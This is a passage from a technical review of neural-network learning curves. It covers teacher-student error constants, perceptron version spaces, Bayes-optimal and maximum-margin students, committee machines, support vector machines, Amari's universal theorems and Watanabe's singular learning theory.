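A unit with half the usual output weight has four times the usual misalignment, but the total error is still 1/(2αβ). *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) describes a related effect earlier in learning, where the unit with the largest output weight transitions first.

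### Activation functions that change the constant

The constant changes if the error is no longer quadratic near the teacher, or if some directions in weight space have no effect on the output.

**Threshold units.** Suppose that each hidden unit outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. When a student unit and its teacher unit disagree, their outputs differ by 2, however small the angle between them. For a single unit the error is therefore 2θ/π, where θ is the angle. The exponent a is 1 instead of 2, and at high temperature the error doubles to

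$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\alpha\beta}.$$

With many threshold units, the terms for pairs of different units are quadratic in the angles and become negligible, so the constant is the same.

A threshold unit's weights end up much closer to the teacher's than a smooth unit's do. Minimising the free energy gives 1 − R = π²/(8α²β²) for one threshold unit, which falls as the inverse square of the amount of data. At αβ = 100, the angle between student and teacher is 0.9° for a threshold unit and about 8° for a ReLU, even though the threshold unit's error is twice as large. The threshold unit's mean squared slope is infinite, so even tiny deviations from the teacher's weights raise the error substantially.

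The formula 1/(αβ) can't hold all the way to zero temperature, where it would give zero error. Ahr and colleagues point out that, unlike smooth networks, networks of threshold units with continuous weights do not jump to perfect generalisation there.

Real S-shaped units lie between the two cases. A steep sigmoid behaves like a threshold until the student's deviations are smaller than the width of the step. For a single unit with g(x) = erf(100x/√2), the high-temperature equations give an error of 0.91/(αβ) at αβ ≈ 11, 0.77/(αβ) at 37, 0.59/(αβ) at 157 and 0.51/(αβ) at about 1,200. A steep but smooth unit therefore ends up with the usual constant. Measurements from only the first part of this curve would give a constant nearly twice as large. Between the early and late parts, the error falls slightly faster than 1/α.

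**Linear units.** The slope of a linear unit never varies, so Var g′ = 0. As with the 10 linear units described earlier, most directions are then flat, and the error falls by a factor of K to

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2\alpha\beta K} = \frac{NT}{2P},$$

the same as for a single linear unit trained on the same P examples. The hidden layer adds weights to the count in α but gives the student nothing more to learn.

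A GELU becomes linear as its slope parameter γ goes to zero, and Richert and colleagues found that the onset of specialisation then moves to very large values of αβ. At γ = 0.1, the variance of the slope is about 0.006, so the wide-network formula gives 1 − R ≈ 80/(αβ). At αβ = 80 this would mean no overlap, so the formula can apply only with far more data. But as long as the slope varies at all, enough data will eventually determine all NK directions and restore the 1/(2αβ) law.

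**Quadratic units.** With g(x) = x², the teacher's output is proportional to the sum of the squares of its weighted sums. Take any two hidden units and replace their weight vectors with

$$J_1' = J_1\cos\varphi + J_2\sin\varphi, \qquad J_2' = -J_1\sin\varphi + J_2\cos\varphi.$$

The sum of their squares stays the same for every input and every angle φ. There are K(K − 1)/2 independent rotations of this kind, one for each pair of hidden units, and none of them affects the error. Subtracting them from the NK weights gives, for K up to N,

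$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2\alpha\beta}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{2N}\right).$$

With 1,000 inputs and 10 hidden units, 45 of the 10,000 directions are flat, and the error is only 0.45% below its usual value. It is 25% below with 500 hidden units and about 50% below with 1,000.

The rotations have a larger effect on the overlaps. Even in a narrow network, no amount of data can match student units to teacher units, so a student can have a tiny error while each of its units mixes several teacher units. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found a specialised solution for 10 quadratic units once α exceeded about 0.7 at β = 10. Rotation changes neither the error nor the weight decay in their model, so this solution must belong to a continuous family of equally good ones.

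Prior knowledge about the weights can remove the ambiguity. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) considers networks in which K is a fixed fraction of N. It predicts that quadratic units specialise if the weights come from a discrete distribution. For instance, if each weight must be +1 or −1, most rotations produce values that aren't allowed. Knowing that the weights are Gaussian doesn't help, because rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. For activation functions with terms beyond the quadratic, the paper predicts that units specialise even with Gaussian weights.

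The higher terms also restore the usual number of directions. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues compared predictions for a unit with a quadratic and a cubic Hermite component at several ratios of K to N, using Bayes-optimal students and noisy labels. The curves differed at moderate α but quickly converged as α increased, as expected if the cubic component leaves no direction flat. The deviation for purely quadratic units, like the one for linear units, therefore comes from an exact symmetry, and a small change to the activation function removes the deviation once α is large enough.

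### Rescaling the activation function

Suppose that the activation function of both networks is multiplied by a constant b. Every squared error grows by a factor of b², and the Gibbs distribution responds as though β had grown by the same factor. The new learning curve is therefore

$$\varepsilon_b(\alpha,\beta) = b^2\,\varepsilon_1(\alpha,\,b^2\beta),$$

where ε₁ is the original one. In the region where the law holds, the right-hand side is b²/(2αb²β). The two factors of b² cancel, so the absolute error is still 1/(2αβ).

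Rescaling the activation function still changes other features of the curve. In a wide ReLU network at high temperature, specialisation begins at αβ = 2π, and the error before that is about 0.091. Doubling the activation function raises this earlier error to 0.36 and moves the onset to αβ = π/2, so the law starts to apply with a quarter of the data. The relative error (the error divided by the variance of the teacher's output) falls by a factor of four at any given αβ within the law's range, so the constant for the relative error does depend on the scale of the activation function.

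Oostwal and colleagues warn against comparing the critical values for sigmoidal and ReLU units directly, because a change of scale shifts them. For wide networks at high temperature, the specialised state becomes the stable one at αβ ≈ 69 for the error function and 6.3 for ReLU, an elevenfold difference. Matching the total output variances would change little, because they are already nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.34. But only the nonlinear part of the output can drive specialisation, and its variance is 0.015 for the error function and 0.091 for ReLU. Scaling the error function up by a factor of about 2.5 matches these nonlinear variances and lowers its transition to αβ ≈ 11, less than twice the ReLU value.

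## What are the constants when the teacher answers only yes or no?

A perceptron's label gives only the sign of the teacher's weighted sum, so a range of weight vectors always fits all the labels. This is why the error still falls as 1/α with clean labels at T = 0. The constant in this law depends on which of these vectors the training rule selects, and with some rules the error does not fall as 1/α.

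### How examples cut the weight space

A perceptron student at an angle θ to its teacher misclassifies a fraction ε = θ/π of inputs, those between the two decision boundaries. The same geometry applies with inputs and weights exchanged. Each training input defines a plane through the origin of weight space, perpendicular to the input, and its label rules out every student on one side. The students consistent with all the examples form the version space, which always contains the teacher.

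A new example eliminates a given student only if its plane passes between that student and the teacher, which happens with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. As the surviving students improve, fewer examples eliminate any given one. At 1% error, a typical survivor agrees with the teacher on 99 of every 100 new examples.

A perceptron with two weights is simple enough to work out by hand. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so the students are points on a circle, and P random examples cut the circle at 2P points. When P is large, the nearest cut on each side of the teacher is π/P away on average. The version space is an arc of average length 2π/P, and the teacher is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Two random points on an arc are a third of its length apart on average, so a student picked at random from the arc has an average error of 2/(3P). The midpoint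 of the arc is a quarter of its length from the teacher on average, so its average error is 1/(2P).

Haussler and colleagues proved a general bound that gives the same power of P for any number of weights. The error of a random surviving student is at most half the expected information, in bits, from the next label. The volume of the version space shrinks as ε^N, so if ε is proportional to 1/P, P labels provide about N log₂P bits in total. The next label then adds about 1.44/α bits, which bounds the error at 0.72/α, compared with the exact value of 0.62/α.

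### A random student and a vote

The random surviving student is the Gibbs student at zero temperature. *Rethinking Generalisation* (2019) notes that in practice one can approximate it well by adding some noise to the standard perceptron algorithm, which corrects the weights after each mistake.

A majority vote among all students in the version space on each new input does better. If all teacher directions were equally likely beforehand, this vote is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other method has a lower average error.

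Both constants come from one number, the overlap q between two random members of the version space. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, calculate that at large α

$$1-q \approx \frac{1}{k^2\alpha^2}, \qquad k = \frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\eta^2}}{1+\operatorname{erf}(\eta/\sqrt2)}\,d\eta \approx 0.7206.$$

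Given only the labels, the teacher could be any member of the version space with equal probability. A random student's overlap with the teacher is therefore also q, and its error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{random}} = \frac{\arccos q}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt2}{\pi k\,\alpha} \approx \frac{0.625}{\alpha}.$$

For the vote, consider the average of all the weight vectors in the version space. On a new input, the students' weighted sums scatter symmetrically around the sum that this average vector produces, so the majority agrees with the average vector. Any two students have an inner product of qN, so the average vector has length √(qN). Its inner product with the teacher is also qN. Dividing by the two lengths gives an overlap of √q, and so

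$$\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} = \frac{\arccos\sqrt q}{\pi} \approx \frac{1}{\pi k\,\alpha} \approx \frac{0.442}{\alpha}.$$

The two errors differ by a factor of √2 because, in a space with many dimensions, the teacher and a random student lie at equal distances from the centre of the version space, in perpendicular directions. The student is therefore √2 times as far from the teacher as the centre is. With two weights, there is only one direction to deviate in, and the ratio is 4/3.

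Opper and Haussler (1991), in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm*, found that the ratio approaches √2 even when the training examples are noisy. According to *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), the 1/α law for the vote also holds when a fixed fraction of the labels is random, as long as that fraction is below 1.

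Averaging just a few students gives most of the improvement. The average of n random members of the version space has an error √((1 + 1/n)/2) times that of a single member. Averaging two students therefore removes 13% of the error, ten 26%, and an unlimited number 29%.

### Why the annealed estimate is too high

The annealed approximation puts the random student's error at 1/α, which is 60% too high. The two-weight perceptron shows why. If we pool the surviving students from all possible training sets and average their errors, the result is 1/P. If we average within each training set first, it is 2/(3P). The pooled average is higher because training sets that leave a long arc of surviving students contribute more students to the pool, and those students are further from the teacher.

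With many weights, such training sets dominate the pool, as in any annealed average. The error still falls as the same power of α because the pooled version space shrinks at the same rate as a typical one. *Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines* (2017) relies on this when it applies the annealed formula to deep networks, which it says should give only qualitatively correct results.

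### The maximum-margin student

Averaging over the version space takes a lot of computation. A popular alternative is to choose the student whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Finding this maximum-margin student is a convex optimisation problem, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

*Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) quotes the maximum-margin perceptron's error as 0.5005/α, and Aubin and colleagues derive 0.500/α. This is 13% more than the error of the Bayes-optimal vote. The review *Neural Networks* gives 0.57/α, but the more precise calculations agree on 0.50/α.

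Aubin and colleagues also studied logistic regression, which fits a probability to each label, with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. As the penalty goes to zero, the solution becomes the maximum-margin student. With the best penalty at each α, the error is within about 0.00001 of the Bayes-optimal value. But the best penalty shrinks as data accumulate, and a fixed penalty doesn't give the Bayes-optimal rate. Simulations with 1,000 weights and standard software matched the theory closely.

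A single perceptron can generalise as well as the vote. Buhot and colleagues trained one by gradient descent on a cost function whose minimum is the Bayes-optimal student, and the simulated errors, extrapolated to infinite N, agreed with the theory. The best student lay close to the edge of the version space, so the student that stays as far as possible from every cut is not quite the best.

General bounds on the error are looser. Haussler and colleagues prove average-case bounds of 2/α for the random student and 1/α for the vote, which hold for any class of rules with the same capacity as the perceptron. Bounds that cover every possible student at once fall only as 1/√α. Aubin and colleagues found that a standard bound based on the margin grows as √α, because the margin shrinks so fast.

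### Rules that change the exponent

Hebb's rule is the simplest way to train a perceptron. It multiplies each training input by its label and adds up the results:

$$J \propto \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \operatorname{sign}(y^\mu)\,\xi^\mu.$$

Each term has an average component of √(2/π) along the teacher's direction, so after P examples the sum has grown to P√(2/π) in that direction. In the other N − 1 directions the terms are random, and they add up to a random walk of length about √(PN). The angle between student and teacher therefore satisfies

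$$\tan\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\alpha}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{0.40}{\sqrt\alpha}$$

at large α. With very few examples, Hebb's rule is as good as the vote, because both have an overlap of about √(2α/π) with the teacher. Later it falls far behind.

Least squares, which fits the labels +1 and −1 as ordinary numbers, has the same problem. Aubin and colleagues obtain an error of 0.2405/√α for any fixed strength of the penalty on the weights. A linear function can't reproduce a step, and the mismatch acts like label noise with variance 1 − 2/π.

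A rough estimate shows why these rules are slower. Suppose that a rule relies on examples within a distance w of the boundary. There are about αw of them per weight, and each locates the boundary only to within about w. Averaging them leaves an angle of about

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{\alpha w}} = \sqrt{\frac w\alpha}.$$

Hebb's rule and least squares use examples at any distance from the boundary, so the width w of the strip they learn from stays near 1 and the error falls as 1/√α. For the Bayes-optimal student, Buhot and colleagues found that the most useful examples lie in a strip whose width shrinks as 1/α, so the estimated error also falls as 1/α.

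The table compares the amounts of data needed for an error of 1%.

| Student | Error at large α | Examples per weight for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal vote | 0.442/α | 44 |
| Maximum margin | 0.500/α | 50 |
| Random surviving student | 0.625/α | 62 |
| Random surviving student, annealed estimate | 1/α | 100 |
| Least squares | 0.241/√α | 580 |
| Hebb's rule | 0.399/√α | 1,590 |

To reach a generalisation error of 1%, a perceptron with 1,000 weights needs 50,000 examples if it maximises the margin and about 1.6 million if it uses Hebb's rule. Reaching 0.1% takes ten times as many examples with the maximum margin and a hundred times as many with Hebb's rule.

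Hebb's rule also depends on the inputs having no structure. If their components are correlated, the sum points towards the teacher's vector multiplied by the covariance matrix, which is usually a different direction. *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* finds that Hebb's rule then generally keeps some error however much data it has, whereas the errors of the random student and the vote still fall to zero.

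### Committees of threshold units

A committee machine extends the perceptron to K hidden units. Each unit outputs +1 or −1, and the network outputs the majority value. A soft committee machine with threshold units instead outputs the sum of the units' outputs, which also reveals the size of the majority.

Winther, Lautrup and Zhang (1997), in *Optimal learning in multilayer neural networks*, solved the case of a large committee learning from another of the same size, with α = P/(NK). Until α = 7.68, the student's hidden units do not specialise. The random student's error levels off at 28%, and the vote's at 21%. Both then drop suddenly, and at larger α

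$$\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} \approx \frac{0.88}{\alpha}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{1.25}{\alpha}.$$

The ratio is √2 again, but both constants are twice the perceptron's. The volume argument explains the doubling. If each student unit is at a small angle θ to its teacher unit, about Kθ/π of the units give the wrong answer on a typical input. When this number is large, the wrong answers shift the sum of the units' outputs by a random amount proportional to √(Kθ). The sum is typically about √K in size, so the shift reverses the majority with a probability proportional to √θ. The error therefore grows as the distance from the teacher to the power a = ½, instead of a = 1 for a perceptron, so 1/(aα) doubles.

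This can't continue in a committee of fixed size, because eventually an input rarely has more than one wrong unit, and that unit matters only if the others are evenly split. The error is then proportional to θ, as for a perceptron. Winther and colleagues therefore expect the perceptron's constants for any finite K at large enough α, and they limit their result to α much smaller than √K. The two formulas for the error agree when the error is about 0.5/√K, or 5% for a committee of 101 units, which is roughly where the changeover should occur. Constants measured for such a committee could be off by a factor of two if the measurements didn't reach large enough α.

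### Support vector machines

A support vector machine is a maximum-margin perceptron that works on features of the input instead of the input itself. A quadratic machine, for example, uses the N input components and all products of two components. Most of its adjustable weights belong to the roughly N²/2 products.

Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky (1999), in *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*, calculated the error for polynomial features up to order z. If the teacher has the same form, the error at large P is

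$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{0.5005}{z!}\cdot\frac{N^z}{P}.$$

There are about N^z/z! features of the highest order, each with one parameter, so the error is again 0.50/α if α is the number of examples per parameter. A quadratic machine with 200 inputs has about 20,000 such parameters and needs about a million examples to reach an error of 1%.

The student learns the linear part of the rule much sooner than the quadratic part. When P is comparable to N, there is too little data to determine the quadratic weights, and the error approaches a plateau, which is at 25% if the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher are equally strong. The error falls towards zero only when P is comparable to N².

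Counting parameters is less straightforward if the teacher is simpler than the student. Dietrich and colleagues gave a quadratic machine a purely linear rule to learn. The machine learns from P = αN examples, even though it has far more adjustable weights than that. Its error falls as α^(−2/3), compared with 1/α for a purely linear machine. The relevant count is the N weights the teacher uses, because the machine gives each product feature much less influence than each linear one.

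The unnecessary features still slow learning down. Each example has a nearly unique pattern of products, which the machine can use to correct its answer on that example with little effect on the others. The linear boundary therefore doesn't have to be placed as exactly. The examples that determine the solution, the support vectors, lie in a strip around the boundary whose width w shrinks only as α^(−1/3). Substituting this width into √(w/α) gives the exponent −2/3 that Dietrich and colleagues found.

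All these exponents also depend on how many inputs lie near the teacher's boundary. When Dietrich and colleagues removed the inputs closest to the boundary, the error of a quadratic machine trained on a quadratic rule still approached the plateau as 1/α. But once P was comparable to N², the error fell faster than any power of α.

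## Does ordinary statistics give the same law?

Ordinary statistics gives the same law as long as the network has a fixed size and its perfect solution is isolated. In the early 1990s, Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues at the University of Tokyo derived the law from the rate at which examples reduce the uncertainty about each parameter, without using a free energy.

Two problems with a single parameter show how this works. In the first, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the teacher labels an input yes if it is above some threshold. After t examples, the nearest inputs on either side of the threshold are each about 1/t away. A student that fits the examples can therefore misplace the threshold by about 1/t and misclassify about 1/t of new inputs.

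In the second case, the task is to estimate a number from t measurements with random noise of variance σ². The average of the measurements is typically off by σ/√t, which shrinks more slowly than 1/t. But regression uses squared error, and half the mean squared error is σ²/(2t). Noise makes the number harder to estimate, but squaring reduces the effect of small misses, so the error still falls as 1/t.

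With m weights instead of one, the contributions add up to mσ²/(2t), or σ²/(2α). This is the error of the least-squares linear student at large α.

### Noisy labels

Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, proved a general version. Their loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the label that actually occurred. The labels are partly random, so even the teacher has an average loss, H₀. The maximum-likelihood student, which makes the training labels as probable as possible, has average losses of

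$$L_{\text{new}} = H_0+\frac{m}{2t}, \qquad L_{\text{train}} = H_0-\frac{m}{2t}$$

on new inputs and on the training examples. With 1,000 parameters and 50,000 examples, the loss on new inputs is 0.01 above the teacher's and the training loss is 0.01 below it. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², this loss is half the squared error divided by σ², plus a constant, so an excess of m/(2t) again means ε = σ²/(2α).

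Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, derive both formulas from the spread of the fitted weights. Let w* be the best weights and ŵ the fitted ones, let Q be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at w*, and let G be the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples. For large t, the difference ŵ − w* is approximately Gaussian with covariance Q⁻¹GQ⁻¹/t. The extra loss on new inputs is then

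$$\tfrac12\left\langle(\hat w-w^*)^{\mathsf T}Q\,(\hat w-w^*)\right\rangle = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(GQ^{-1})}{2t}.$$

If the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, G equals Q and the trace is m. Each direction in weight space then contributes 1/(2t), regardless of how steep the loss is in that direction, much as in equipartition.

The training loss has nearly the same curvature as the true loss and has its minimum at ŵ, so it is lower at ŵ than at w* by the same m/(2t). At w* it averages H₀. At ŵ, the true loss therefore exceeds the training loss by m/t on average, and adding m/t to the training loss gives an estimate of the loss on new inputs. This is the idea behind Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models.

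### Labels without noise

Amari proved in *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) that for noiseless binary classifiers with d adjustable parameters, the average predictive entropy falls as d/t, where t is the number of training examples, whatever the architecture. Predictive entropy measures the remaining uncertainty about the next label. It is the average loss of a student that predicts each label with a probability equal to the share of the version space that assigns that label.

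When a label arrives, the students that voted for it are the ones that survive. If Z_t is the volume of the version space after t examples, the probability given to the next label is therefore Z_{t+1}/Z_t, and the loss is ln Z_t − ln Z_{t+1}. The version space has a width of about 1/t in each of its d directions, so its volume shrinks as t^(−d) and

$$\langle \ln Z_t-\ln Z_{t+1}\rangle \approx d\,\ln\frac{t+1}{t} \approx \frac dt.$$

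With noisy labels, the width in each direction is about 1/√t, so the volume of plausible parameters shrinks only as t^(−d/2). The same subtraction then gives d/(2t), which explains the factor of two between the theorems. Each noisy example gives the student less information about the parameters, so the student loses less by not knowing them in advance.

The perceptron with two weights, whose students are points on a circle, has d = 1 and gives d/t directly. After P examples, the next input cuts the arc of surviving students with an average probability of 2/P. A cut is equally likely anywhere along the arc, so the label's average entropy is ½ when a cut occurs. Multiplying the two gives a predictive entropy of 1/P.

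The error rate has no such universal constant. In a large perceptron, the predictive entropy is 1/α, but the constant in the error depends on which surviving student, or vote of students, makes the prediction. The theorem assumes that the network stays the same size while t grows, so it doesn't conflict with the doubled error constants of very large committee machines, which apply only while α is much smaller than √K.

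Haussler and Opper show that the Bayesian student's excess loss, summed over n training examples, equals the mutual information between the parameters and the observations, which is how much the observations reveal about the parameters. For a model with finitely many parameters, this total grows as the logarithm of n, and *Predictability, complexity and learning* uses the coefficient of that logarithm to measure the model's complexity.

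Opper and Haussler (1995), in *Bounds for Predictive Errors in the Statistical Mechanics of Supervised Learning*, proved upper and lower bounds on this total. The bounds meet when the number of examples m is large, and the information gained from one more example then falls as d/m. Here d describes how fast the volume of rules within a given distance of the true one shrinks as that distance decreases, so it can differ from the number of parameters. If distance is measured by excess loss, d is the D/a of the volume argument, which equals the number of weights for noiseless classification and half that number for smooth regression with noise.

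### Why a random draw has twice the error

If the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², labels with total squared error 2E have probability proportional to e^(−E/σ²). The Gibbs distribution at training temperature T = σ² is therefore exactly the Bayesian posterior over teachers given the data, assuming that all weight vectors were equally likely beforehand.

At that temperature, the true teacher and a randomly drawn student are two independent draws from the same posterior distribution. For any new input, their outputs scatter independently around the posterior mean with equal variance. The mean squared difference between the student and the teacher is the sum of the two variances, while the mean squared difference between the posterior mean and the teacher is only one variance. A random student therefore has exactly twice the squared error of the posterior mean. *The committee machine*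 (2018) proves this with the Nishimori identity, which states that the teacher and the random student are interchangeable. For the perceptron the ratio was √2, because its error is proportional to the distance from the teacher instead of the squared distance.

*Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) gives the losses at other temperatures. With noise of variance 1 and a teacher that the student can match, averaging over the posterior gives an excess loss of d/(2n) at any T, and a single random student has

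$$\frac{(1+T)\,d}{2n}.$$

This agrees with the earlier result for linear students, where T + σ² replaced σ². The random student's training loss differs from the teacher's by (T − 1)d/(2n), which is zero at T = 1. So, on average, a random draw from the posterior fits the training data exactly as well as the teacher does, while the maximum-likelihood student fits them better.

### Four types of learning curve

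Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, asked which other curves are possible for machines that make decisions. They defined the error as the probability of a wrong decision and found four cases.

| Labels | Machine | Correct parameters | Error after t examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Deterministic | A single point | a/t |
| Noiseless | Deterministic | A region with positive volume | a/t² |
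| Noisy | Deterministic | – | a/√t |
| Noisy | Stochastic | – | c + a/t |

The constants a and c differ from case to case.

The 1/t² curve is easiest to see in the threshold problem. Suppose no inputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and the teacher's threshold is in this gap. Every threshold in the gap then has zero error. After t examples, the thresholds that fit the data extend beyond the gap by about 1/t on each side. A threshold chosen at random from these lies outside the gap with probability of order 1/t, and if it does, its error is also of order 1/t, so the average error is of order 1/t².

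We would expect the 1/√t curve if noise increases the uncertainty about the boundary to 1/√t while the error stays proportional to the displacement. The last case has the same form as Amari and Murata's law, with a floor that comes from the randomness of the labels.

The classification uses the annealed approximation, which gives the wrong constant even for a noiseless perceptron. Noisy labels also do not always produce a 1/√t curve, since the Bayes-optimal vote can still follow a 1/α law.

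### Worst-case theory

Worst-case bounds from computer science lead to a similar rate. They depend on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. A perceptron with N weights has a VC dimension of N.

With n noiseless examples and VC dimension d, the best achievable worst-case error is of order d/n, which is of order 1/α for the perceptron. The usual bound for an arbitrary student that fits all the examples is larger by a factor of about ln(n/d). Worst-case theory therefore gives the same 1/α law, up to a logarithmic factor, but does not determine the constant.

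A worst-case rate can also misrepresent the shape of a learning curve, because the worst distribution may change with n. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the error could fall exponentially for every distribution while the upper envelope of the curves falls only as 1/n. They instead fixed the distribution, let n grow, and asked what rate a learner can achieve for every distribution if the constants may depend on the distribution. For noiseless labels and any class of at least three rules, they proved that the best rate is exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow.

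Which of these applies depends on whether one can keep asking for the labels of inputs forever, choosing each input according to the earlier answers, with both labels always possible. If so, no learner can guarantee a rate faster than 1/n. Thresholds on a line are an example, because each question splits the interval of possible thresholds and either answer leaves an interval that can be split again. If the threshold has to be a positive whole number, the first answer that puts it below some value leaves only finitely many candidates. The questions then run out, and the error can fall exponentially.

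Arbitrarily slow rates occur if a harder game can also go on forever. Its k-th question covers k inputs at once, and all 2ᵏ patterns of answers must be possible. This game can go on forever for the class of all functions, but not for perceptrons, because they can't produce every pattern on more than N inputs. Perceptrons do include thresholds on a line, so their rate is 1/n.

The 1/n law for perceptrons therefore doesn't depend on the inputs being Gaussian. The theorem concerns what a learner can guarantee for all distributions, so error can still fall faster on particular ones, as in the 1/t² curve for inputs with a gap. The constant can also be large. Bousquet and colleagues cite a result by Antos and Lugosi that, for some classes of VC dimension d, for every learner there is a distribution on which its error is at least about d/(2n) for infinitely many n.

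### Students with surplus hidden units

Amari and Murata's proof requires a regular model, in which one set of weights is best and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. A student with more hidden units than its teacher breaks this condition. If training also adjusts the output weights, an extra unit has no effect when its output weight is zero, whatever its input weights are. Two units can also have identical input weights and split one output weight between them in any proportion. The sets of weights that match the teacher perfectly then form lines and surfaces that cross, and near a crossing the loss is not quadratic. Statisticians call such a model singular.

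Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of Bayesian learning for these models. According to Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, the excess loss of the posterior average is still inversely proportional to n,

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac\lambda n,$$

again for noise of variance 1. The coefficient λ comes from the volume of nearly perfect students. The prior probability of students with an excess loss below ε shrinks as ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of ln(1/ε). In a regular model λ is d/2, which restores the usual law. In a singular one it is smaller, provided that the prior doesn't exclude the singular points.

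For a small example, take a student with two weights, a and b, and output abx. The inputs have variance 1 and the teacher always outputs zero. The student's error is ½a²b², so it is perfect whenever either weight is zero. If both weights are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 before training, the fraction of students with error below ε is

$$V(\varepsilon) = s\left(1+\ln\frac1s\right), \qquad s=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

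Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ shrinks this fraction by a factor of 7, whereas the factor would be 100 for a regular student with error ½(a² + b²). Apart from the logarithm, V is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ and the excess loss is 1/(2n), compared with 1/n for two ordinary weights.

The logarithm slightly lowers the loss. An early statement of the theory by Watanabe gives the next term in the expansion, which here is −1/(n ln n). With a million training examples, this term is still about 14% of the size of the leading term, so measurements would approach the 1/(2n) law very slowly.

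A surplus unit lowers λ much more when it has many inputs. If it has 100 input weights and one output weight, a small output weight makes its effect negligible, and the other 100 weights can be almost anything. Its λ is therefore ½, compared with 50.5 for a regular model with 101 parameters. In *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) found an error of 1/(2n) for a student with one hidden unit and a teacher that outputs zero, whatever the number of weights.

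That result depends on the prior. Amari and colleagues used a uniform prior, which gives the zero function great weight because so many parameter values produce it. When they switched to the Jeffreys prior, which is zero at the singular points, the error again grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

λ is hard to calculate for larger networks, and *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) notes that its general dependence on network size is unknown. In one solved case, a network with one input, one output and H hidden units, λ grows only as √H. With 100 hidden units and a teacher that outputs zero, λ = 5, whereas a regular model with the same number of weights (200) has λ = 100.

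This advantage depends on Bayesian averaging. A maximum-likelihood student picks the single best fit, and surplus units give it more ways to fit noise. *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 1998) reports that the maximum-likelihood error of a three-layer linear network is larger when the student has surplus units than when it has none. In simulations of small sigmoid networks with 100 training examples, the error reached a minimum partway through training and then rose, but only when the student had surplus units. For linear networks, Fukumizu proved that stopping early helps because the surplus weights are still small at that stage.

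Stochastic gradient descent has a similar problem. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) shows that extra hidden units in a linear student raise the final error because they pick up noise from the labels, even though they don't expand the set of functions the student can represent. Whether surplus units make λ/n the relevant law therefore depends on how the student is trained as well as its architecture.

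### A direct test

Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves* (1995), tested the m/(2t) law on networks with up to 256 parameters and 32,768 training examples. The networks had one layer of sigmoid units and four outputs, which gave the probabilities of four classes. They gave each teacher random weights, drew every training label at random from the teacher's probabilities, and trained a student of the same architecture. They measured the student's loss on 100,000 test examples and averaged it over 128 to 512 training sets.

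The loss should approach a straight line with slope m/2 when plotted against 1/t. The table compares this prediction with the fitted slopes. A label such as 8-8-4 gives the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs. Each parameter count is the total number of weights and biases. The paper gives 212 for the 16-10-4 network, but the total is 214.

| Network | Parameters, m | Predicted slope, m/2 | Fitted slope |
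|---|---|---|---|
| 16-4-4 | 88 | 44 | 47 |
| 8-8-4 | 108 | 54 | 57 |
| 16-8-4 | 172 | 86 | 98 |
| 16-10-4 | 214 | 107 | 104 |

The agreement is good, but the prediction m/2 is slightly too high. The output layer turns four sums into probabilities, and adding the same amount to all four doesn't change the probabilities. Weight space therefore has one flat direction for each hidden unit and one for the biases. Excluding these directions from m lowers the predictions to 41.5, 49.5, 81.5 and 101.5, and the fitted slopes are 2% to 20% steeper than these values.

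A correction proportional to 1/t² could explain slopes that are too steep. Müller and colleagues expected one with a coefficient of order m², and it was clearly visible at intermediate t. In the 8-8-4 network, it accounted for the loss from about 500 to 3,000 examples, where the excess loss fell faster than 1/t. Above 3,000 examples, or about 28 per parameter, the m/(2t) term alone was enough. The linear student has a correction of the same order, since 1/(2(α − 1)) expands to 1/(2α) + 1/(2α²) + ….

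Below about 400 examples, the curve was again linear in 1/t, but with a slope of 24, as if fewer than half the parameters contributed. In this range the student's hidden units had not yet specialised. A measure of how well they matched the teacher's units, including their output weights, rose from 0.35 at 100 examples to 0.9 at 8,000.

The 16-10-4 network needed more than 5,000 examples to reach the m/(2t) range. The researchers report that for larger networks, such as 16-12-4, this range shrinks and eventually lies beyond the 32,768 examples they could simulate.

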